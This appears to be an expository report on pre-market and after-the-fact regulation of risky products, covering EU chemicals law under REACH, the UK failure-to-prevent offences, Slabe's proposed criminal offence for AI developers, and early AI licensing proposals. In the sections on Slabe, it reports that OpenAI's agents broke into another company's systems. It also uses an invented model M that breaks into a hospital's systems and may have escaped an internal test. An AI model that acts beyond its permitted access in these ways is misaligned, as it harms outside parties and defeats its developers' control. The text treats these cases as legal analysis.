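Tonnage is a rough stand-in for exposure, as computing power or the number of users might be for an AI model. It works badly for a chemical that companies make in small amounts and put in face cream, or one they make in huge amounts and use up inside a sealed plant.

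A company can depart from these standard requirements if it gives a scientific reason. It might argue, for instance, that tests on a closely related substance already answer the question, which is known as read-across. Companies that register the same substance have to share animal data and split the cost. Before running the larger animal studies, they must send a proposal to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), to avoid killing animals in unnecessary tests.

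ECHA then checks that the file is complete. Software originally did the whole check, but since 2016 staff have also reviewed some parts by hand, because companies had been filling in the boxes without giving the information. ECHA registers a substance without finding that it is safe, so a registration number means only that the agency has received the data. A company that presents the number as official approval is misleading its customers.

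### The no-effect level and the risk ratio

The company must reach a conclusion about risk in its chemical safety report. If the substance is hazardous, the company works out how much of it people can take in without harm, estimates how much they will take in from each use, and compares the two.

The first figure is the derived no-effect level, the exposure that people should not exceed. The company usually starts with the highest dose that did no harm in an animal study and divides it by several safety factors. Suppose rats on 400 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day showed no ill effects over 90 days. ECHA's guidance suggests dividing by 4 because rats have a faster metabolism than people, by 2.5 for other differences between the species, by 10 because some people are more sensitive, and by 2 because a lifetime is longer than 90 days. Multiplied together, these factors come to 200,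 so the no-effect level is 400/200 = 2 milligrams per kilogram a day.

The risk characterisation ratio is the exposure divided by this level. If customers take in 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day, the ratio is 0.5/2 = 0.25. A ratio below 1 counts as adequate control of the risk. If the exposure were 3, the ratio would be 1.5, and the company would have to lower it, for example by diluting the product, or advise against that use.

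The formula is stricter when the evidence is weaker. If the company had only a 28-day study, the guidance would replace the factor of 2 with 6. The same animal dose would then give a no-effect level of about 0.67 and a ratio of 0.75. The company can sometimes get a higher no-effect level by running the longer study, which is a good incentive for a regulator to build in.

A ratio of 0.25 does not mean a 25% chance of harm. The ratio also covers only one substance at a time. If ten chemicals damage the liver in the same way and each has a ratio of 0.25, someone exposed to all ten could have a combined ratio of 2.5, although the risk is described as under control in every report. Carlos de Prada, who runs a Spanish campaign against toxic products, makes this objection in El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026). Some substances, including many that cause cancer by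 damaging genes, may have no safe level to divide by.

Nobody at ECHA has to agree with any of these figures before sales begin.

### Dossiers that failed the compliance check

ECHA later examines the content of some files, in what REACH calls a compliance check. The law originally required it to check 5% of all files. In 2018 it completed 286 checks and found important safety information missing in 211, or 74%. ECHA chooses many of the files because it suspects a problem, so the rate among all files was probably lower.

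Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and Environment Agency provided a better estimate by screening nearly all the dossiers, more than 1,800, for substances registered at 1,000 tonnes or more. In 2015 they reported that 58% failed to meet at least one of the requirements they checked, and that many of the others were too complicated to judge in a screening. A further project, published in 2018, looked more closely at companies' reasons for leaving out standard tests and found that about a third of dossiers failed. The two projects used different methods, so the lower figure does not prove that the dossiers had improved.

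A dossier can fail even if the chemical is safe. Often the company had relied on data from another substance, a method called read-across, without showing that the two were similar enough. But these were the chemicals Europe used most, and for many of them nobody could say whether they harmed unborn children, which was the kind of information REACH was supposed to produce.

In 2019 the Commission and ECHA agreed a plan to do more checks, and the following year the Commission raised the legal minimum from 5% to 20%. ECHA says it had checked about 21% of full registrations by the end of 2023. It processed 13,749 registration dossiers that year, many of them updates, according to its *Annual Report 2023 Executive Summary*. It carried out only about 300 compliance checks in the same year, although one check can cover several companies' registrations.

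When ECHA finds a gap, it orders the company to fill it by a deadline, which may be years away if the study is long. National authorities have to punish a company that ignores the order. In the meantime the company can normally keep selling, so it loses no sales by being slow. The same is true of a drug company with a follow-up study outstanding.

### Authorisation of the most dangerous substances

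REACH requires actual permission for a much smaller group of substances. A substance may qualify if it causes cancer, damages genes or fertility, or builds up in living things without breaking down. ECHA puts such substances on a candidate list, which had 235 entries at the end of 2023. The Commission can then move a substance to the authorisation list and set a date after which nobody may use it without authorisation.

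A company can obtain an authorisation in two ways. If the substance has a safe threshold, the company can show adequate control, meaning that exposure stays below the no-effect level. The Commission must then grant the authorisation even if a safer substitute exists, though the company has to submit a plan for switching to it. If there is no safe threshold or the company can't stay below it, the company must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Where there is no known safe level, the company must also keep exposure as low as is technically and practically possible, a duty that resembles ALARP.

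Suppose that a plating process will cause an estimated two cancers, which economists value at €10 million, and that closing the plants would cost €300 million. The benefits outweigh the risk, but the Commission must still refuse to authorise the process if a suitable alternative exists. Drug law has no such rule, so the FDA will approve a drug even if a safer one already treats the same disease. The extra condition makes sense for chemicals because the workers who breathe the fumes get little of the €300 million.

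### The chromium trioxide judgment

Manufacturers use chromium trioxide, which causes cancer and damages genes, to give metal a hard surface that resists wear and rust. In 2015 the German company Lanxess and others applied to use it for six broad purposes, on behalf of customers across Europe. The European Parliament objected in 2019. In December 2020 the Commission authorised most of what the applicants had asked for, and the Parliament took the Commission to court.

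The applicants thought that about 1,590 sites might be doing one kind of plating, but they had measured workers' exposure at only 23 companies, fewer than 2% of the total. The sites differed in layout, ventilation and automation, so the 23 could not represent the rest. The Commission replied that nobody could expect measurements from more than 1,500 sites, that its advisers had assumed the worst case, and that the authorisation required companies to monitor exposure and report back.

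The Court of Justice annulled the disputed parts of the authorisation in April 2023 (case C-144/21). It accepted that every scientific assessment involves uncertainty, but held that the Commission may authorise such a substance only if the remaining uncertainty is negligible. The Commission itself had called the uncertainty about exposure significant. Later monitoring could not make up for evidence missing at the time of the decision. The size of the application did not justify leniency either, since a company would then have to prove less the more uses it applied for.

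Alternatives raised the same problem. The Commission's advisers had found no suitable alternative overall, but could not rule out that one existed for a limited number of products. The Commission responded by authorising only uses that needed a "key functionality" such as hardness. The Court pointed out that the Commission had not specified how hard the product had to be. Each customer could therefore set its own standard and decide that no alternative met it, even though the Commission was required to verify that condition in advance.

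A broad application has trouble with this test because an alternative may exist for some of the products it covers. Suppose it covers 100 kinds of product, each with a 99% chance of having no alternative. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of the 100 has an alternative is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The applicants may be right about almost every product and still be asking for some authorisations that the law forbids. The Court had applied the same principle to lead chromate paints in 2021, when, according to Courthouse News, it held that the Commission must establish that there is no alternative before it authorises anything.

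The Commission had warned that a stricter test could require thousands or even millions of separate assessments. In its later, milder guidance, *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21 (European Parliament vs. Commission)* (2025), the European Commission explains that applicants can group products that need similar performance, provided that an inspector can tell which group each product belongs to. Twelve pending applications had fallen short, and the Commission asked those companies for more information. Other applications have passed. In one chromium trioxide decision after the judgment, the European Commission (2024) found that the applicant had met its burden of proof on alternatives and had submitted a plan for replacing the substance.

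A commentary in the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023), which reprints the judgment, says the Parliament won in court more or less what it had failed to win politically. The result was less clear for the workers. A strict burden of proof protects people only if the product stays off the market while the question is open, and here the substance stayed in use. The Court kept the authorisation in force for a year so that its safety conditions would not lapse at once. When the year ran out, the Commission had not taken a new decision, and under REACH a company that applied in time may keep using a substance until the Commission decides. As of May 2025, the plating companies could therefore continue without the authorisation's monitoring and other conditions, although ordinary workplace limits still applied.

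Authorisation has also overloaded the authorities. ECHA received 100 applications and review reports in 2023, and its committees gave opinions on 58 uses. In April 2025 ECHA proposed replacing authorisation for chromium trioxide and similar substances with a restriction, the other main tool in REACH. A restriction sets the same limits for everyone, which saves much paperwork, but the authorities have to show that the risk is unacceptable. For most chemicals already on the European market, the regulator still has to prove the case for a ban, as the EPA did with asbestos.

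### The American amendment of 2016

Congress amended the 1976 Act in 2016 and dropped the words "least burdensome". The EPA now ignores cost when it decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, and considers it only when choosing how to address that risk. In March 2024 it used the new powers to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, though it gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to stop using it. Opponents challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit.

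The change for new chemicals was just as large, because the EPA must now make a finding on each one before a company can start production. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. If it has too little information to tell, it must issue an order that forbids or limits the chemical until the company supplies more. The EPA has 90 days, which it can extend to 180. If it misses the deadline, it refunds the company's fee, but the company has to keep waiting, whereas before the change it could have started production. GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA had typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time.

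American law still requires no minimum set of tests for a new chemical, so the EPA often has to estimate toxicity from the chemical's structure and from similar substances. Europe requires the tests but makes no finding on safety when it registers the chemical. Drug law requires both the tests and a finding. Meeting both requirements would be very expensive for a company that sells a substance by the tonne at a few euros a kilogram, which probably explains why neither system requires both for chemicals.

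### The abandoned revision of REACH

The Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH. It considered making companies register polymers, which include most plastics and are currently exempt, and letting ECHA revoke the registration of a company that fails to supply its data. After several delays, the Commission's quality-control board rejected a draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision, because companies needed legal certainty (National Law Review, *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026).

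HuffPost's *La Comisión Europea entierra la reforma de los químicos peligrosos* reports that chemical makers, who face high energy prices and Chinese competition, were relieved. Environmental groups accused the Commission of giving in to lobbying. De Prada told El Español that more than ten years can pass between the first official steps against a dangerous substance and a restriction on it, and that companies then often switch to a similar but less-studied chemical. A separate deal in June 2026, described in the European Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026), simplified the rules on cosmetics, fertilisers and labelling but did not change REACH.

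REACH was still fully in force in September 2026. The Commission plans to simplify it by amending its technical annexes, which does not require a new law. These amendments could still increase the data that companies must supply for low-tonnage chemicals. They are unlikely to extend registration to polymers or change the registration procedure, so a company with a study missing from its file will probably keep its registration until a national authority acts.

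## Failure-to-prevent offences since 2010 and the proposal to extend them to AI

A European chemical company has to send in a file before it starts production. The British failure-to-prevent offences demand nothing in advance.

Parliament created these offences because large companies were hard to convict. Under the older English rule, a company was guilty of bribery only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" took part, in practice a director or someone close to that rank. Prosecutors could meet this test with small firms, where the owner often negotiates contracts in person. In a multinational, the person who pays the bribe may be a local agent whom no director has met. A failure-to-prevent offence instead punishes the company for failing to stop the bribe.

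### The three offences

The first failure-to-prevent offence is in section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010*. The underlying crime is bribing someone, including a foreign official, to win or keep business or a business advantage for the company. An associated person is anyone who performs services for or on behalf of the company, such as an employee, agent or subsidiary. The offence applies to companies and partnerships of any size. British ones are liable wherever they do business, and foreign ones are liable if they do any part of their business in the United Kingdom. A French manufacturer with a sales office in London could therefore commit the offence if its agent pays a bribe in Brazil.

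The company has a defence if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent such bribes. Some people worried about this wording, because procedures that failed to stop a bribe were in one sense inadequate. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2019 that "adequate" should mean no more than reasonable in all the circumstances, and Parliament used the word "reasonable" in both later offences.

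The *Criminal Finances Act 2017* covers helping someone else to evade tax. A company can be guilty only if a taxpayer fraudulently evades tax and an associated person knowingly helps while working for the company. For example, a bank commits the offence if its adviser deliberately helps a client hide income, but not if the client deceived the adviser. The adviser need not have meant to benefit the bank. The offence applies to companies and partnerships of any size if the tax is British. A parallel offence covers foreign taxes, but only if the case has a link to the United Kingdom and the conduct would be criminal in both countries.

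The fraud offence in the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* took effect on 1 September 2025, according to *Focusing on Prosecuting Corporates* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Kingsley Napley. The underlying crimes include false accounting, fraudulent trading and fraud by false representation. The associated person, again an employee, agent, subsidiary or other provider of services, must intend to benefit the company or a client whom the person serves on its behalf, though this need not be the main motive. The Home Office gives the example of a salesperson who misleads customers to earn more commission, which depends on sales that also benefit the company.

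Only large organisations can commit the fraud offence, meaning those that met at least two of three conditions in the previous financial year: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million. A company with 300 employees, £30 million in turnover and £10 million in assets is not covered because it meets only the first.

The tax offences allow the same two defences as the fraud offence. An organisation can prove either that it had reasonable procedures or that it was unreasonable to expect it to have any. The second defence has no equivalent in the Bribery Act, and the Home Office interprets it narrowly. It says a public authority dealing with a sudden crisis might qualify temporarily, but a court will rarely excuse a company that never assessed its risks.

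For all three offences, the prosecutor must prove that a person linked to the company committed the underlying crime, and the company must prove its defence. The penalty is a fine, which has no upper limit in the more serious cases. For the tax and fraud offences, a court can also make a serious crime prevention order, which restricts how the company does business.

### The six principles

The government has published guidance on each offence, based on the same six principles. The Fraud Advisory Panel's introductory guide, *Criminal Finances Act 2017* (2020), notes that the principles for tax mirror those for bribery, and the Home Office used them again for fraud. For example, suppose a large company sells home insulation through self-employed agents who earn commission.

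1. **Top-level commitment.** The directors should reject fraud even when that loses sales. They should pay for prevention over the long term and give the head of compliance direct access to the board.
2. **Risk assessment.** The company should look for opportunities, motives and excuses. Its agents visit customers alone, earn nothing unless they sell, and may tell themselves that everyone in the trade exaggerates the savings.
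3. **Proportionate procedures.** It might pay part of the commission only after telephoning the customer to check what the agent promised. If it decides to leave a particular risk alone, it should record the decision and who made it.
4. **Due diligence.** It should check the agents' histories and keep the right to dismiss those who break the rules.
5. **Communication.** It should train the agents and give them a safe way to report fraud. A ban from the directors achieves little if sales managers encourage staff to ignore it.
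6. **Monitoring and review.** It should look for patterns in complaints, investigate them and update its procedures.

The Home Office also recommends that people who did not write the prevention plan test it, and that the company then judge the residual risk. It does not set a level at which that risk becomes acceptable. A company must do more where it has more control, so a court would demand closer supervision of an employee than of a subcontractor's staff. Compliance with another regulator's rules does not automatically count as a defence.

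### R v Skansen Interiors

Skansen Interiors was the first company to contest a bribery charge under section 7. It refurbished offices in and around London and had about 30 employees. In 2013 it won two contracts worth £6 million in total. Its managing director had arranged to pay a project manager at DTZ, the firm running the tender, who could pass Skansen information and recommend it to his colleagues. Skansen paid him £10,000 against false invoices and was due to pay £29,000 more.

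A new chief executive arrived in January 2014, became suspicious and ordered an investigation. He also introduced an anti-bribery policy, because the company had none. The managing director agreed to follow it but tried to make the last payment a few days later. The company stopped the payment, dismissed him and reported the matter to the police. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, charged the company anyway. It said that a conviction would send a message to the industry.

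*The Jury is Out on Compliance in the First Test*, by Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson, whose law firm acted for Skansen, describes the arguments at the 2018 trial. The defence argued that a company working in one room did not need elaborate controls and that nobody needs a written policy to know that bribery is wrong. It pointed to the company's general policies on honest dealing, one of which hung on the office wall, and to its checks on invoices. It also argued that the company had blocked the largest payment. The prosecutor replied that Skansen had not responded to the 2010 Act, had put nobody in charge of preventing bribery, and had kept few records. The company could not show that its staff had read the general policies.

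The jury convicted. Skansen was by then dormant and had no assets, so the judge imposed an absolute discharge, meaning no punishment at all.

Juries do not give reasons, so the case left no ruling on what adequate procedures are. Ashurst's *Section 7 failure to prevent bribery offence*, a law firm's commentary, concludes that companies face a "high bar" once a bribe has taken place. Skansen is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be right, because the company had no specific precautions against bribery and the man who arranged the bribes ran the business. A jury might well take a different view of a company that had done a great deal to prevent an offence and still failed, and an AI developer is more likely to be in that position.

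### Agreements and pending trials

Most cases end in a negotiated settlement. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, available since 2014, the prosecutor charges the company but suspends the case while the company pays a penalty and carries out reforms. A judge has to approve the terms, and the prosecutor drops the charge if the company keeps to them. The largest British agreement over failure to prevent bribery, with Airbus in 2020, was worth €991 million. Other companies have pleaded guilty, including the oil services company Petrofac, which a court ordered to pay £77 million in 2021.

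The most recent agreement, with the defence manufacturer Ultra Electronics, covers bribery in Algeria and Oman. A judge approved it on 1 May 2026, eight years after the company reported its suspicions to the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud and bribery. New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026) reports that Ultra will pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs, and report on its anti-bribery programme for three years. It was the SFO's first such agreement in five years and only its twelfth.

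Two contested trials may produce more guidance. In April 2025 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) charged United Insurance Brokers over payments that its American intermediaries allegedly made to officials in Ecuador between 2013 and 2016 to win contracts worth $38 million. This would be the SFO's first case of the kind before a jury, according to its *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery*. MLex's *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims* reports that the trial is due in June 2027. The accountancy firm Bennett Verby, the first company charged with the tax offence, has a provisional trial date of 27 September 2027 in a case about research tax credits, according to VinciWorks, which sells compliance training.

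Trowers & Hamlins, a law firm, found no reported prosecution or settlement for failure to prevent fraud nearly a year after the offence took effect. This is little evidence of whether the offence works, because it does not apply to earlier frauds and the Ultra investigation took eight years.

Prosecutors have tried to make settlements more attractive. Since April 2025, the SFO's policy has been to invite companies that report themselves and cooperate fully to negotiate a settlement, barring exceptional circumstances (Mayer Brown, 2025). Prosecutors also now consider whether a company's procedures would give it a defence before deciding whether to charge it, according to Mondaq's *Major Law Reforms And Shifting SFO Guidance Impacts Corporate Criminal Enforcement*. A company with good procedures may therefore never reach court, and other companies may never learn what it did right.

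The SFO has a mixed record against defendants who contest charges. Solicitors Journal's *Can the SFO restore its credibility?* (2026) describes how the SFO's London Mining case collapsed after almost a decade, when the office admitted that old software had missed nearly 600,000 items of evidence. An AI company could contest a charge with more money and more complicated evidence than most defendants.

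The offences can change how companies behave even when few are prosecuted. Mondaq's *The Compliance Conundrum* acknowledges that the increase in prosecutions many people expected never came, but considers the changes in how companies manage bribery risk significant. That is plausible, since a company can't know in advance whether it will be prosecuted. But this is the impression of lawyers who advise on compliance, and companies can write policies without preventing many bribes.

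### Slabe's proposal

An AI system can cause harm that would be a crime if a person caused it, even when no identifiable person has committed a crime. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) pointed out this gap in criminal law and explored punishing the AI itself. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes punishing the developer. Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge who previously worked as a lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, published the proposal on 28 August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July.

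It is hard to hold a company criminally liable for such a break-in under either American or English law. An American company is liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, and an English company for those of its senior managers. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the English rule to all crimes, according to Baloch, Herd and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Newsletter*. An AI system is neither an employee nor a senior manager, and the law does not recognise it as having a guilty mind.

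Slabe takes the British fraud offence as his model, though he thinks Congress could enact a version too. The prosecutor would have to prove two things:

- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. The system need not have known or intended anything.
- The defendant developed and deployed the system. Using it inside the company counts as deployment.

The company would then avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

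Including internal use is a large step. A drug can hurt few people while it stays in the laboratory, but an AI agent with an internet connection can attack outsiders before anyone has bought it. A law that applied only to products on sale would not cover such attacks.

The draft also departs from the British model by requiring proof only of harm, not of an underlying crime. The court would not have to decide whether a machine acted dishonestly, but the choice of threshold becomes very important. If the threshold were simply £100 million of loss, an AI trading agent that outbid rival investors within the rules might cause them to lose more than that, and its developer would have to prove its innocence although nobody had done anything wrong. The statute would therefore have to list the kinds of harm it covers, such as deaths or damage to computers.

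A second gap is that the defendant must have both developed and deployed the system. Many businesses build products on models that other companies developed. If such a business removes the safeguards and causes a disaster, it may not count as the developer, and the company that developed the original model may say that it did not deploy that version. Lawmakers could fix this by defining "developed" and "deployed" carefully.

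### Slabe's case against the alternatives

One alternative is to treat the AI as if it were an employee. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, has proposed that when a company controls an AI system and benefits from it, the law should attribute the system's conduct to the company. Existing corporate crimes would then apply without a new statute for each harm. Slabe calls this elegant but gives three reasons for preferring his own offence. First, the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt under the American rule of attribution. Second, a court would need to find a guilty state of mind. Diamantis would infer this from patterns of harmful conduct, which may be difficult and expensive to prove. Third, the prosecutor would still have to fit a machine's behaviour to a crime defined for people.

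The second reason is the strongest. A single disastrous break-in is not a pattern, so attribution might work least well in the worst case. The first reason matters less than it seems, because a prosecutor or sentencing judge can take good safeguards into account even if they are legally irrelevant to guilt.

The other alternative is strict liability, under which a company is liable for harm even if it took care. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier AI. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, argues that the most powerful AI companies cannot be trusted to take reasonable care. An article in Noema magazine also argues for strict liability, because ordinary negligence law requires a victim to identify a well-established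 precaution that the developer failed to take and prove that it would have prevented the harm.

Slabe accepts much of this for civil claims, where the purpose is to compensate victims. He also thinks strict rules suit lesser offences, such as missing a reporting deadline. But he objects to serious criminal convictions without fault, because they would condemn even a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right, and the condemnation would then mean less. American courts have generally confined strict criminal liability to offences with modest penalties. Slabe cites *Dotterweich* and *Park*, the cases on food and drug executives, as precedents for separating the harmful act from the question of fault. He also worries that punishing careful and careless developers alike would deter useful work. He argues that this would do society more harm with AI, which has many beneficial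 uses, than with transporting nuclear waste, which has one narrow purpose.

This last argument is weaker than the one about blame. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will still release a product whose profits exceed that harm, so strict liability need not stop useful work. But it could if the company receives only a small share of the product's benefits and bears all of the losses.

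Slabe does not expect many convictions. He wants companies to change their behaviour, and he wants trials that examine their safeguards in public. He also thinks a conviction, unlike an award of damages, could support an order to withdraw a model or put the company on probation under a supervised compliance programme.

### Model M in a criminal court

Under present British law, a prosecutor could not charge the company in the invented case of model M with failure to prevent fraud. M is not a person, so it cannot be an associated person. Computer break-ins are not on the list of frauds, and ministers probably could not add them by regulation, because they may add only crimes of dishonesty, crimes similar to those listed and certain money laundering offences. Also, no one intended the break-in to benefit the company.

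Slabe's offence removes all three obstacles. The prosecutor would show from computer records that M entered the hospital's systems and caused the £200 million loss. The company could blame the hospital for weak security, but that would not help much if M had materially contributed to the harm. The company developed M and sold access to it, so the second element would be easy to prove. The result would be the same if M had escaped from an internal test.

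The main issue in court would then be the company's precautions. Suppose it had run a million test sessions without a break-in. By the rule of three, this result excludes only rates above about 3 in a million. At a billion sessions a year, a rate just below that limit would mean almost 3,000 break-ins. The true rate was far lower, but the company did not know that at release. A prosecutor would ask why it went straight to a billion sessions without first running a smaller trial, from which it could have learned more before exposing so many people.

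A written risk assessment that mentions break-ins could help either side, because it would show both that the company was diligent and that it knew of the danger. If the assessment omitted break-ins, the company could be asked why nobody had thought of them. Writing no assessment at all would be a poor strategy, because the British guidance treats a missing one as almost inexcusable.

Arguing that no precaution could have stopped this particular break-in would be a good answer to many negligence claims, but not to a charge modelled on the British offences. The defence to those offences depends on whether the company had reasonable procedures, so a company with poor ones is guilty even if good ones would also have failed. Slabe's version also omits the defence that it was not reasonable to expect any procedures, so M's developer could not plead that nothing would have worked.

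### What counts as reasonable when every method leaves serious risk

Slabe leaves the court to choose what to compare the company's precautions with. This is the hardest question, and the answer could decide the verdict.

Suppose most developers test their agents and monitor a sample of sessions, and that for M this leaves an expected one break-in a year, with an expected harm of £200 million a year. A rival has published the best method available, which checks every action before it takes effect. It would cost M's developer 5 pence a session, or £50 million a year, and reduce the expected number of break-ins to one in ten years and the expected harm to £20 million a year.

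If the court uses **industry practice** as the benchmark, it will acquit the developer whichever method the developer chose. The best argument for this benchmark is fairness. A company can find out what its competitors do but can only guess what a jury will think it should have done, and nobody should get a criminal record for guessing wrong. The Home Office tells companies to consider best practice in their sector. English courts have also given weight to common practice in civil cases. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a judge held that an employer may follow a general practice that has worked for a substantial period without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad.

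That qualification is a problem for AI developers, whose practices are recent and have not been free of mishaps. An industry can also be careless as a whole. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so each could protect itself by doing no more than the others.

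When the benchmark is the best available method, the developer is convicted if it kept to the usual practice and probably acquitted if it adopted the better method. The case for conviction is that spending £50 million would have prevented an expected £180 million of harm to outsiders. The ALARP test in British safety law already requires at least this much. The companies that build the most capable models also know the most about controlling them, so it is reasonable to expect more of them than of an ordinary business. This benchmark would reward developers who publish better methods, because their competitors would then have to match those methods.

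However, the best method may be a competitor's secret, or may have appeared only a week before the break-in. Under the British fraud offence, courts judge a company's procedures as they stood at the time of the crime, so precautions that were excellent when M went on sale could be out of date a year later. A court would have to allow companies some time to adopt new methods.

**Not releasing at all.** On this reading, even using the better method may not give the developer a defence. Every developer has one precaution that always works, which is to keep the model off the market and away from outside systems. If the company argues that no known method would have made M safe, it admits that it released M anyway, a decision in which the hospital had no say. The House of Lords considered a similar question in *Latimer v AEC* (1953), where a worker slipped on a factory floor after a flood, although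 his employer had spread all the sawdust it had. The court asked whether a prudent employer would have closed the factory, and decided that the danger was not grave enough. This implies that closure might have been the only reasonable course if the danger had been graver.

In M's case, for example, suppose each session is worth 10 pence to the company and its customers together, or £100 million a year. The expected harm from release under the usual practice is £200 million, so a reasonable company would not go ahead. With the better method, the benefit after paying for it is £50 million and the expected harm is £20 million, so release looks defensible. A court that still ruled out release would in effect be imposing strict liability, which Slabe set out to avoid. A court might still do so if the possible harm were thousands of deaths, since few people would accept that in exchange for slightly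 cheaper office work.

The main objection to this benchmark is that it makes a jury do a regulator's job too late. The hospital would already have lost £200 million by the time the company learned that it should not have released M, and the jurors would have to estimate the value of a billion sessions that had gone well. The benchmark also does not easily fit the text of the British offences, because a decision not to trade is hardly a "procedure", though Slabe's word "precautions" is broader.

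The best available method fits his proposal most closely, since he also describes the defence as proof that the company took all reasonable care. But a court could adopt that standard and still ask whether release was reasonable at all when the remaining danger was extreme. If lawmakers want a consistent answer to that question, they should address it in the statute or give it to someone who can decide it before release.

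Slabe's offence would therefore work quite differently from the four pre-market regimes:

| | Slabe's AI offence | Drugs (US) | Nuclear power (US and UK) | Medical devices (US and EU) | Chemicals (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An AI system causes harm above a threshold | A company wants to sell a new drug | A company wants to build or run a reactor | A company wants to sell a device | A company makes or imports a tonne or more a year, or wants to use a substance on the authorisation list |
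| **Timing** | After the harm | Before sale | Before construction and before operation | Before sale | Before manufacture, import or listed use |
| **Who proves** | The prosecutor proves the harm and the link to the company; the company proves its precautions | The company | The company | The company | The company, but the authorities must justify a restriction |
| **Test** | Reasonable precautions and due diligence | Benefits outweigh risks, with substantial evidence that the drug works | US: reasonable assurance of adequate protection. UK: risk as low as reasonably practicable | US: reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to an earlier device. EU: conformity with legal requirements | Registration: a complete file. Authorisation: adequate control, or benefits that outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative |
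| **Residual risk** | No fixed limit; depends on the benchmark the court chooses | Acceptable if the benefit is large enough | US: acceptable once protection is adequate, whatever the need for power. UK: acceptable if further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth | Acceptable if benefits outweigh it; in the EU, only after reduction as far as possible | The company judges it at registration; the Commission judges it at authorisation |
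| **Sanction** | Criminal conviction, possibly with an order to withdraw the model | No approval, or loss of approval; prosecution for selling without it | No licence, or loss of the licence; prosecution for some safety failures | No approval or certificate, or loss of it; recall | No lawful production, import or listed use; national penalties |

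## The first proposals to license AI, 2016 to 2024

Slabe wants courts to judge AI developers after a disaster. Ten years earlier, Andrew Tutt, a US Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argued that criminal law and lawsuits would be inadequate to deal with the problem. He thought developers of the most dangerous systems should need permission before selling them.

### Tutt's agency for algorithms

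Tutt's blog post *An FDA For Algorithms* (2016) began with an accident three weeks earlier, in which one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California. The company's engineers were unsure how far the car was to blame. In the full article, *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Tutt expected more cases like this because engineers who use machine learning may be unable to predict a program's failures or explain them afterwards. For example, when IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it answered "Toronto" to a question about American cities, and its engineers could only guess why.

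Tutt proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by complexity and danger. Most would need no approval. A company could not sell the most complex and dangerous ones until it had shown that they were safe and effective for their intended use, and that satisfactory measures would prevent harmful misuse.

The "intended use" part of this test works poorly for frontier models. Tutt was thinking mainly of programs with one job, such as driving a car or diagnosing a disease. People use a frontier model for thousands of jobs, many of which its developer never considered, so a regulator could not test it for each one.

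### The Senate hearings and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Licensing was mostly an academic idea until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, told a Senate committee that the country needed a licensing regime, with guarantees of security before companies deployed their models. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told another committee that he supported licences that depended on a risk assessment before deployment (both quoted in Salvador, 2024, *Certified Safe*). At Altman's hearing Gary Marcus, a retired professor and critic of the industry, asked for an FDA-like regime to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*). A witness from IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

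Altman's testimony is now mainly of historical interest. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a law. Companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would need a licence from an independent body. To get one, a company would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents, and the body could audit applicants. A British company would offer much the same evidence in a procedures defence. The senators also wanted victims to be able to sue, so they intended to combine licensing before release with liability after harm. Congress did not enact the outline.

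### Licences for capability and licences for use

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) helped to establish the term "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon. The definition covers models that might have such abilities, because nobody can tell before testing which ones do.

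Anderljung and colleagues treat licensing as one option, alongside an authority that could punish companies for breaking safety standards. A licence would cover deployment and possibly development. The company would assess what dangerous things its model could do and how well people could control it, and outside experts would check the assessment. Depending on the result, the company might release the model freely, release it with safeguards, or keep it off the market. It would repeat the assessment if important new information emerged after release. They admitted that their definition was too vague for a statute.

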